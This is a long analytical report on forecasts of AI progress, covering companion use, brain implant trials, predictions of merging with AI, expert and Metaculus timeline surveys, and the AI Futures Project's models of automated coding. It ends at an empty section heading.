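Wording matters just as much for forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expects 15% of adults to use AI for companionship at least once a day by 2030, up from an estimated 6% in 2025, and 30% by 2040. Its definition of companionship also covers emotional support, social interaction and simulated relationships.

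On a narrow definition, even the 6% starting point looks too high, since it exceeds the share who told Pew that they ever use chatbots for companionship. It is more believable on the broad definition. In the Elon survey, 36% of companion users used chatbots daily for any purpose, so daily companion use on that survey's definition was at most 10% of adult internet users. Reaching 15% would then require growth of at least half in four years. That seems quite possible, since *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about a quarter of adults already used chatbots every day. On Pew's narrower question, 15% would be nearly four times the share who use chatbots for companionship at all.

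Younger adults use AI for companionship and emotional support more than older adults do, which gives some reason to expect growth. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 7% of adults under 30 use AI for companionship, compared with 1% of those 65 and over. For emotional support, the figures are 20% and 2%. Teenagers' use is not clearly higher than young adults'. Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) cites a separate Pew survey in which 16% of teens used AI for casual conversation.

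How often people use companions is also a poor measure of how attached they are. Of the companion users in the Elon survey, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, but only 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it, and 36% wouldn't miss it at all. Asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family and 11% chose AI.

### Wearable devices

Gottfried and colleagues found that about four in ten American adults had a smartwatch. Owning one is a poor measure of AI use, because people can use a watch to count steps and read messages without ever talking to an AI system.

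Devices built around an AI assistant have been less successful. In November 2023 Humane, a start-up founded by former Apple employees, announced the AI Pin, a small computer that clipped to clothing and answered spoken questions. It reached customers in April 2024, only slightly late, but sales fell far short of the company's hopes. The New York Times reported that Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 Pins in the first year and had received about 10,000 orders by the launch. In February 2025 Humane sold most of its assets to the computer maker HP and switched off the Pin's service, which left the devices nearly useless.

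Smart glasses have sold much better. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban glasses with Meta, reported selling more than 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025. Some buyers probably wanted a camera and headphones in a familiar frame, so sales don't measure how often people use the assistant. People had to carry the Pin as an extra object to use its AI, while the glasses replaced something many of them already wore.

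### From neural signals to commands

Brain implants have far fewer users, but researchers can measure what the implants do much more precisely. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, still fire brief electrical pulses in patterns that depend on the intended movement. Electrodes pick up the pulses, and the implant sends the data to a computer.

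During calibration the person watches a cursor move and tries to move a hand along with it. Software learns how the activity at each electrode relates to the intended direction. In the simplest version,

v = W r + b

where r is a list of the firing rates at all the electrodes, v is the speed and direction of the cursor, and W and b are numbers that the software fits during calibration. Speech systems work in a similar way but estimate which speech sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model then picks the most likely words.

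Engineers often measure performance in bits per second. In a test where the user selects highlighted squares in a grid, a common formula is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − E) / t

Here N is the number of squares, C and E are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and t is the time in seconds. In a grid of 900 squares, one correct selection a second with no mistakes gives 9.8 bits per second. The figure measures how fast someone can issue commands, which is very different from how fast they think.

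The data rate depends partly on how many neurons the electrodes can record clearly. Adding electrodes helps, but doubling them doesn't double the data rate, because neighbouring neurons carry overlapping information. Electrodes can also move, and the software must then be retrained. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that every electrode thread pushed into the cortex displaces tissue. The patent describes an alternative in which surgeons would lay lab-grown neurons on the brain's surface and let them grow into it.

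### What the trials have shown

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, has put implants in more people than any other company discussed here. Its first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, according to Vance's *The Merge*. Weeks later several threads slipped out of his brain and he lost the ability to control a computer cursor with the implant. Neuralink restored it by changing the software that interprets the signals, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026).

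*Neuralink* (2026), a compilation of the company's announcements by the fan site Tesla Mag, gives results for the 21 people who had implants by late January 2026. Several controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, the average range for an able-bodied person using a mouse, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Some typed at up to 40 words per minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, each linked to a letter. One used his implant for up to 17 hours a day. These figures come from the company, and the typing speed is a maximum, so a typical user may be much slower.

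Peer-reviewed results for speech are also impressive, but they come from very few people. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2024, Card and colleagues described a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. With 256 electrodes, he communicated at about 32 words per minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation, and the system got 97.5% of his words right.

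That system needed a cable through the skin. Paradromics, a Texan company, has a wireless implant with more than 400 electrodes. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant* reports that the first trial participant, a 68-year-old woman whose speech most people can't understand, has used the implant to talk with her grandchildren by phone. It also worked when she only imagined speaking. Paradromics plans to enrol ten people and will follow this first participant for six years.

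Doctors can implant Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube with electrodes, without opening the skull. They pass it through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. In a year-long trial with six people, no one had a serious device-related problem in the brain or blood vessels, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*. The procedure took a median of 20 minutes. But electrodes inside a vein are further from individual neurons than electrodes placed in the brain itself, and the participants gave simple commands, such as pointing and clicking.

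In November 2026 Synchron confirmed that it had paused trials of its second-generation device because of a fault in the cable between the implant and its electronics. The company reported no safety problem, and according to Infobae it made the decision itself. Synchron has yet to run the larger "pivotal" trial that US regulators require before a company can sell such a device.

Neuralink reached that stage first, announcing in late November that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its pivotal trial, LINK. Some people with ALS may be eligible. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant, and that the company hasn't announced the trial's size or length. China has moved faster. Fierce Biotech's *Epia Neuro launches with BCI device to help stroke patients* (2026) describes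 a "world-first commercial approval" there for a Neuracle system designed to restore some hand movement after spinal cord injury.

Larger controlled trials exist for devices outside the skull. Kandu's *BCI Study Published in Stroke* (2026) summarises a randomized trial of the company's own product. A headset detects when a stroke patient is trying to move a weak hand, and a handpiece then moves it. Among 62 patients, those who used the device improved 4.5 points more on a scale of arm function than those who did ordinary exercises (interval 1.9 to 7.1). The comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from reading brain signals, since the control group had no handpiece. The researchers also stopped the trial early because the results were good, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

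### Predictions of merging with AI

Vance describes "the Merge", a Silicon Valley phrase, as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. The table compares predictions about the Merge, and about the implants that might lead to it, with events up to late November 2026.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: a product for people with severe brain injuries | 2017 | about 2021 | Neuralink's device is still experimental |
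| Musk: an implant that people without disabilities can use | 2017 | 2025 to 2027 | Neuralink's listed trials are for patients |
| Musk: Neuralink's first human implant | 2019 | end of 2020 | January 2024 |
| Musk: Neuralink's first human implant | late 2022 | mid-2023 | January 2024 |
| Musk: high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery | December 2025 | 2026 | At least 30 participants in total |
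| Neuralink: first implants in healthy people | by early 2026 | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: human brains linked to the cloud | 2024 and earlier | 2030s | Open |
| Kurzweil: humans merged with AI | 2005 | 2045 | Open |

Musk's 2017 estimates depended on conditions including regulatory approval and good results in patients. Regulators caused some of the delay. Reuters' *Musk* (2025) reports that the FDA rejected Neuralink's first application for human trials in 2022 over safety concerns. But anyone forecasting a medical implant should allow for such objections. In 2019 Musk expected the first implant in about a year and a half, but it took four and a half years.

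His forecast for 2026 is harder to judge. Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* quotes his promise of "high-volume production", but Musk gave no number. Neuralink had 12 recipients in September 2025, 21 in late January 2026 and at least 30 by late November. If the last figure is close to 30, the rate slowed from about two new recipients a month to about one. This is stronger evidence against high-volume use than against high-volume production, because a factory could still be making implants for the coming trial.

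Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects tiny robots in the blood vessels of the brain to connect it to computers in the 2030s. Nobody has shown such a device working in a person. Surgical implants have helped paralysed patients type faster, but they don't support his date because they use a different technology and don't solve the problem of getting robots safely into a healthy brain.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote an essay about a human-AI merge in 2017. Inc. Russia gives his dates as 2025 to 2075 and notes that he considered merging the best outcome for humanity. Altman offered the range as a summary of other people's guesses. The prediction has no clear measure because he defined a merge very loosely, so that it could mean electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. Under the second meaning, the 31% of companion users who call their chatbot a friend might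 already count.

In January 2026 Altman's start-up Merge Labs raised $252 million from investors including OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. Merge Labs wants to use ultrasound instead of electrodes to reach more neurons with less surgery. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that a commercial product could take years or decades. Altman has said he wouldn't have anything implanted in his head, though he would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer.

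### The missing steps to enhancement

A successful LINK trial would bring a product for patients closer, but it would leave most of the case for implanting healthy people untouched.

Healthy people would need much stronger evidence that brain implants are safe, because they have less to gain. Neuralink reported no serious device-related harm among its first 21 participants, but that doesn't rule out a risk as high as about 13% per person. At that risk, a group of 21 would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no such harm. A company would need around 300 participants with no serious device-related harm to rule out a risk above 1% with the same confidence. It would also need many years to learn what happens as implants age.

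To be useful to healthy people, the implant would also have to work better than hands and speech. Matching a mouse transforms the life of someone who can't move, but a healthy person can already use a mouse. Forty words per minute is an ordinary typing speed and about a quarter of the speed of speech. More electrodes may raise these figures, but at some point the limit becomes how quickly a person can decide what to do or say.

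Most proposals for merging people with AI also need information to flow into the brain. Sending in simple sensory signals is well established, as cochlear implants have delivered sound to deaf people for decades. No trial has put a fact, a memory or a line of reasoning into someone's brain. Reading complex thought is almost as far off, since current systems decode attempted or imagined movement and speech. In those cases, researchers know what the person was trying to do and can train the software on that.

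Paradromics expects its platform to eventually provide "direct AI interaction". A patient who can type with an implant can already write to a chatbot, but the answer still comes through a screen or speaker. To show that implants enhance healthy people, researchers would have to find that healthy volunteers do better with an AI system when they use it through an implant than through a keyboard or microphone.

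## Surveys of experts and forecasting panels

Surveys put the same question to hundreds or thousands of people, so their results depend less on any one person's enthusiasm than the dates Musk, Kurzweil and Altman have each given for merging with machines. Recent middle estimates for when AI will have broad, human-level abilities range from 2028, for a system that passes a short list of tests, to 2098, for machines that can do every occupation. Much of that range comes from the wording of the questions.

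Three organisations produce many of the dates that journalists and policymakers quote. AI Impacts, a Californian research group, has sent a long questionnaire to AI researchers four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute asks new questions every month of the LEAP panel, which forecast that AI will assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time.

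### AI Impacts: thousands of researchers, one questionnaire

According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts invited every author it could reach who had published at six leading venues for AI research, five conferences and a journal, to take its 2023 survey. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI risks would have no special reason to reply. Respondents received $50 each for finishing the survey, regardless of how accurate their forecasts were.

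The latest survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had contacted by mistake. Each respondent sees only a random subset of the questions, so the number who answer any one question can be much smaller.

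On timing, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. AI Impacts has usually averaged them:

F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here n is the number of respondents, and Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone arriving by year t. The headline date is the year in which the average, F(t), reaches 50%. This can differ from the median respondent's date. If three people give probabilities of 90%, 40% and 20% for 2042, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2042, even though two of the three think the milestone will probably come later.

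AI Impacts asks about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" arrives when machines can do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt, and assume that science continues without major disruption.

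| Survey | 50% date for all tasks | 50% date for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for all tasks barely changed in the first six years, then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, which is an obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also expanded its list from two venues to six in 2023, so it surveyed a different mix of researchers. The list stayed the same for the next survey, when the date moved another five years earlier, so that change is better evidence that researchers had changed their minds.

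A 50% date of 2042 still leaves some probability for the next few years. In 2023, the respondents' combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents to that survey also gave AI at least an even chance of reaching each of two narrower milestones by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model on its own.

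### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in the latest survey it was 56 years later.

It may be that no individual respondent made this mistake, since *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that some participants got the question about tasks and others the one about occupations. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and chance alone can't plausibly explain gaps of more than half a century between the two groups' answers in repeated surveys.

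Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. One likely cause is that AI Impacts asks about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before asking about all occupations. Beforehand, it also has respondents name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they have a hard case in mind. People who get the question about tasks may think of typical tasks instead. The difference matters because both milestones require machines to master everything on the list. If a list has 100 items and machines have an independent 99% chance of mastering each by some date, their chance of mastering all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

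Respondents may also take "task" to mean something with clear instructions and an end, like the items in METR's benchmark, whereas an occupation includes noticing what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes. If so, they gave an earlier date for benchmark-style work than for whole jobs. AI Impacts hasn't tested which explanation is right, so neither date can be treated as the researchers' real view.

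Readers can easily mix up the definitions too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone, which is the definition behind the 2047 forecast.

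The format of an answer can matter even more than the wording of the question, at least for rare events. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the risk of death by lightning, had a median of 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once and that nobody knows which format gives more reliable answers. The format probably matters less for AGI dates, since people find it easier to express a 30% chance than a one-in-a-million chance. AI Impacts still accepts that its respondents' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable", and it keeps several versions of its questions so that readers can see how much the answers vary.

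### LEAP: the same people, month after month

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses LEAP's experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy research. At its launch in 2025, the panel had about 340 experts and 60 superforecasters (people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). About 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions for comparison. The institute usually reports each group's median.

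Surveying the same people again shows whether they have changed their minds, which AI Impacts can't establish when its respondents change between surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who had also answered in mid-2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all participants, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

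The same wave included LEAP's AGI forecast. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two requirements:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

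The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that agreement never comes this century. Assuming agreement this century, the median expert also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between the last two dates, it passes 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the date that assumes agreement. These figures combine medians from separate answers, so they may not match any individual expert's view, but they imply that the typical expert gives AGI, as defined here, much less than a 20% chance by 2030.

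A footnote to the report defines AGI differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a higher standard of performance than the 90th percentile, but possibly a lower standard of breadth than 90% of the tasks in every occupation. The forecast also depends on future opinion, since a system could meet the definition for several years before a majority of panelists agreed that it did.

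### LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon

LEAP's nearer-term forecasts are easier to test. Panelists estimated when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Panelists also predicted the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, which was 1.5 hours in April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

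On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. With this one result, the model almost reached the level that experts expected by the end of December. (Naam's figure of 4 hours is a less precise reading from METR's chart.)

The experts' two forecasts together imply a sudden slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings, which they expected within about eight months, or one doubling every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, which they expected to take three to four more years. That is one doubling every two and a half to three years, roughly, which is far slower than any rate METR has measured. Some experts may have expected training budgets or computing power to run short. Others may have thought of eight hours of real work instead of METR's tidy tasks. Or they may have extended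 the trend for the near date and relied on a general sense of difficulty for the far one. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to one doubling every 10 to 20 months.

Medians also hide a great deal of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues split the variation in LEAP's forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central estimates

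About half of the total variation in the forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half comes from disagreement between experts. Even a wide interval from one expert therefore leaves out about half of the variation, because another equally qualified expert would put the interval somewhere else. In 2025, for example, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts put the chance at about 81% or more and another quarter at about 30% or less.

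In another survey, which closed shortly before 12 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about government limits on releasing AI systems. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's odds of such a restriction as 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as such a restriction because it came after the models' release. The forecast also matters for AGI dates, since forecasters often assume that disruptions such as restrictions won't happen.

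### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each one, at that time, as the best match for what had happened. The average predictions were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid. The question soon drew criticism.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and can plan and book a week's family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard argued that without an option for stagnation, the choices could lead people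 to treat substantial progress as the minimum. As evidence that this minimum was too high, Bouchard cited Metaculus forecasters, who didn't expect such household robots until mid-2032.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied in the same discussion, though not as a spokesman for the institute. He said panelists only had to pick the best match, so anyone who expected stagnation could choose "slow". Adding scenarios, he argued, would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. He said the question wasn't designed to capture extreme outcomes and that LEAP's other questions covered a wider range. Some people had even complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

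Murphy answered the complaint that pessimists about AI progress had nothing to choose, but not the complaint about anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards whatever they have just read. To measure anchoring, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a set of scenarios that starts lower. Murphy said that LEAP was testing such framing effects and would publish the results. The software part of the slow scenario now looks less ambitious, because the 50% time horizon measured by METR passed eight hours in early 2026, although on tidier tasks than freelancers get. The household robots in the scenario remain harder to achieve.

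Bouchard's other criticism was more damaging. The institute had reported the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress, but panelists had predicted a share of votes. The two are different, as a simple equation shows:

V = p × a + (1 − p) × b

V is the share of votes that a panelist expects "rapid" to receive, and p is the probability they give to rapid progress. If rapid progress happens, a is the share of members who recognise it. If it doesn't, b is the share who choose "rapid" anyway. If the members will all agree on what happened, a is 100%, b is zero, and V equals p. But if a is 70% and b is 15%, an expected vote of 23% means a probability of only about 15%.

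Murphy defended reading the answers as probabilities. Researchers sometimes score forecasts against a group's later judgement to reward accuracy on questions with no objective answer. But he agreed that the report should have explained this and included the words "best matching". In December 2025 the institute went further and rewrote the result as a prediction of what 23% of panelists would say. The blogger titotal had also pressed for the correction. The AGI question of spring 2026 avoids the problem because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree.

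### Metaculus: anyone can forecast

Anyone can register on Metaculus and answer as many or as few questions as they like. For each question the site publishes a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Some tournaments offer prizes, but on most questions people compete only for points and a place in the rankings.

The points come from a logarithmic score, which rewards honest probabilities. Suppose someone believes that an event has a probability q but reports p. Their expected score is

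q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

which is highest when p equals q. Exaggerating in either direction therefore lowers the score they can expect. The incentive is much weaker for distant events, since a forecaster may have to wait decades to learn whether a prediction of AGI in 2050 was good.

Metaculus has two well-known questions about general AI. In the one with easier criteria, forecasters predict when a "weakly general" system will become publicly known. A single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It must also score at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

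The harder question is about the first "general AI system". To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test that uses text, images and audio, with judges who try to expose it as a machine. It must use robotic hands or similar equipment to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It must also average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and score 90% on a set of interview-style programming problems.

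The forecast date for the weakly general system fell from the early 2040s to the late 2020s in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. In late July 2026 it was 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters, so it has moved little in four years even though AI has improved greatly. The median date for the general system was about half a century away in 2020 and about 2031 by the end of 2024. In late July 2026 it was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

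Odd details in the definitions probably help explain why the forecast dates have stopped getting earlier. The SAT requirement limits how many past exams a system may have seen in training, which is hard to check for a model trained on much of the internet. AI companies have little reason to run an old video game under the site's conditions. The model car requirement makes the harder question partly a forecast about robotics, so a system that could do any office job but couldn't handle small parts would fail.

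### How much comes from the question

The surveys' forecast dates differ both because respondents disagreed and because they were forecasting different things. To separate these effects, each comparison in the next table changes only one factor.

| What differs | What stays the same | 50% dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks or all occupations | AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 | 2042 and 2098 | 56 years |
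| With or without the condition that AGI arrives before 2100 | LEAP experts and definition | 2050 and about 2057 | about 7 years |
| Date of the survey, 2023 or 2024 | AI Impacts' question about tasks | 2047 and 2042 | 5 years |
| Weakly general or general AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2028 and 2032 | 4 years |
| Experts or superforecasters | LEAP's definition and condition | 2050 and 2047 | 3 years |

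The wording of AI Impacts' questions affects the forecast date far more than which of LEAP's two groups of forecasters is answering. It is harder to tell how much of the remaining gap between organisations comes from definitions and how much from who answers. LEAP excludes physical work, which Metaculus's harder question and AI Impacts include. That should make LEAP's date earlier, yet only AI Impacts' date for occupations is later. Definitions therefore can't explain all of the disagreement, and some of it must come from who answers.

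Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an online survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. The survey defined AGI fairly loosely, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or 2029 to 2031.

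In the same survey, 52.4% said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of respondents must therefore believe both this and that AGI exists or will arrive within five years. They may expect the breakthrough soon, but their answers could also be another sign that people answer survey questions without checking that their views are consistent.

### Who answers, and how old the answers are

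The AI Impacts survey probably has too few respondents from the leading AI companies, because it recruits from conferences where these companies now publish less. Their staff may well expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Their sample was too small to measure the size of the difference.

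Adding the missing AI company staff would change AI Impacts' average only slightly. If they should make up 10% of the sample, are entirely absent, and would give a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, including them would raise the average for that year from 50% to 54%. A forecaster who thinks these staff know much more than other researchers would have to give them extra weight, and a survey can't establish how much. They see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at companies that expect rapid progress, and many own shares in those companies.

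The same problem affects researchers in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take up work on the dangers of AI. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in that field gave a median AGI date of 2033, far earlier than LEAP's.

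To estimate response bias in its 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked up details of many people who hadn't responded. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to take part, and those who responded expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. The true average forecast may therefore be somewhat earlier than the published one. Only about 10% of respondents described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, so people with that interest can't have dominated the results.

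Delay is a bigger problem for the latest AI Impacts survey, which was published 21 months after its fieldwork. Over that period, METR's time horizon grows about tenfold on its slowest trend, a doubling every 196 days, and almost thirtyfold if it doubles every 131 days. The respondents answered before METR had introduced the measure. News reports in September 2026 presented 2042 as a new forecast, but the survey records what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

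LEAP publishes much faster, but even its forecasts can go out of date within weeks. After the survey wave of November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute noted that GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% on a difficult programming benchmark, the level the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030. Metaculus forecasts can change within hours, but only if forecasters return to a question. A forecast made in 2024 and never updated still counts a little towards the median.

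## Scenarios and mathematical models of automation

Scenarios and mathematical models spell out the reasoning behind a forecast date, which surveys usually leave out, so readers can change an assumption they disagree with and see how far the date moves. The best-known examples come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. They moved their forecast dates later during 2025, then several years earlier during 2026.

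### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, with appendices of numerical forecasts. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote it, outlines the story in *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of the year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The US government takes notice in early 2027 and starts bringing AI companies under its influence, without fully nationalising them.

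The forecasters have since explained that the story was close to their modes, the years they thought most likely, which were mostly 2027 or 2028, but faster than their medians. The title is therefore easy to misread as the group's median forecast. The mode and the median can be years apart. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and a smaller chance in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80% chance that the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027. Forecasts of AI are often lopsided in this way, because a milestone can come decades after the most likely year but only a few years before it.

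Every added detail makes a scenario less likely. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the scenario's AI systems adopt, and says any specific guess about such goals would be unlikely to be right. A scenario can show how one event might lead to another, but its dates need separate support.

### From computing power to an automated coder

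In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier calculations with the AI Futures Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes. The model's basic quantity is effective compute:

E = T × A

T is the computing power used to train an AI system. A is software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half the computing power to reach the same level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold. If compute grows fourfold, E grows about twelvefold a year.

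The model's first stage estimates how much effective compute a company needs for an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Originally, the group extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon until it reached the threshold each forecaster had chosen. The model allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, AI help with research, and doublings that get easier as the horizon gets longer.

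Nobody knows the right threshold. Kokotajlo set it at three years of human work until spring 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered it to one year. At four months per doubling, this change alone moves the forecast for the automated coder about six months earlier.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged this weakness and added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

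months to automated coder = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift at which coding counts as automated, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and 5 months for d, which put the automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028.

The date depends heavily on today's uplift. An uplift of 1.2, the upper end of the range the group drew from METR's second trial with programmers, gives May 2029, while an uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives September 2027.

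A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates, but they aren't independent because he estimated the thresholds and growth rates for all of them. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing these numbers, but conceded that they might still have leaned towards what they already believed.

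### From automated coding to self-improvement

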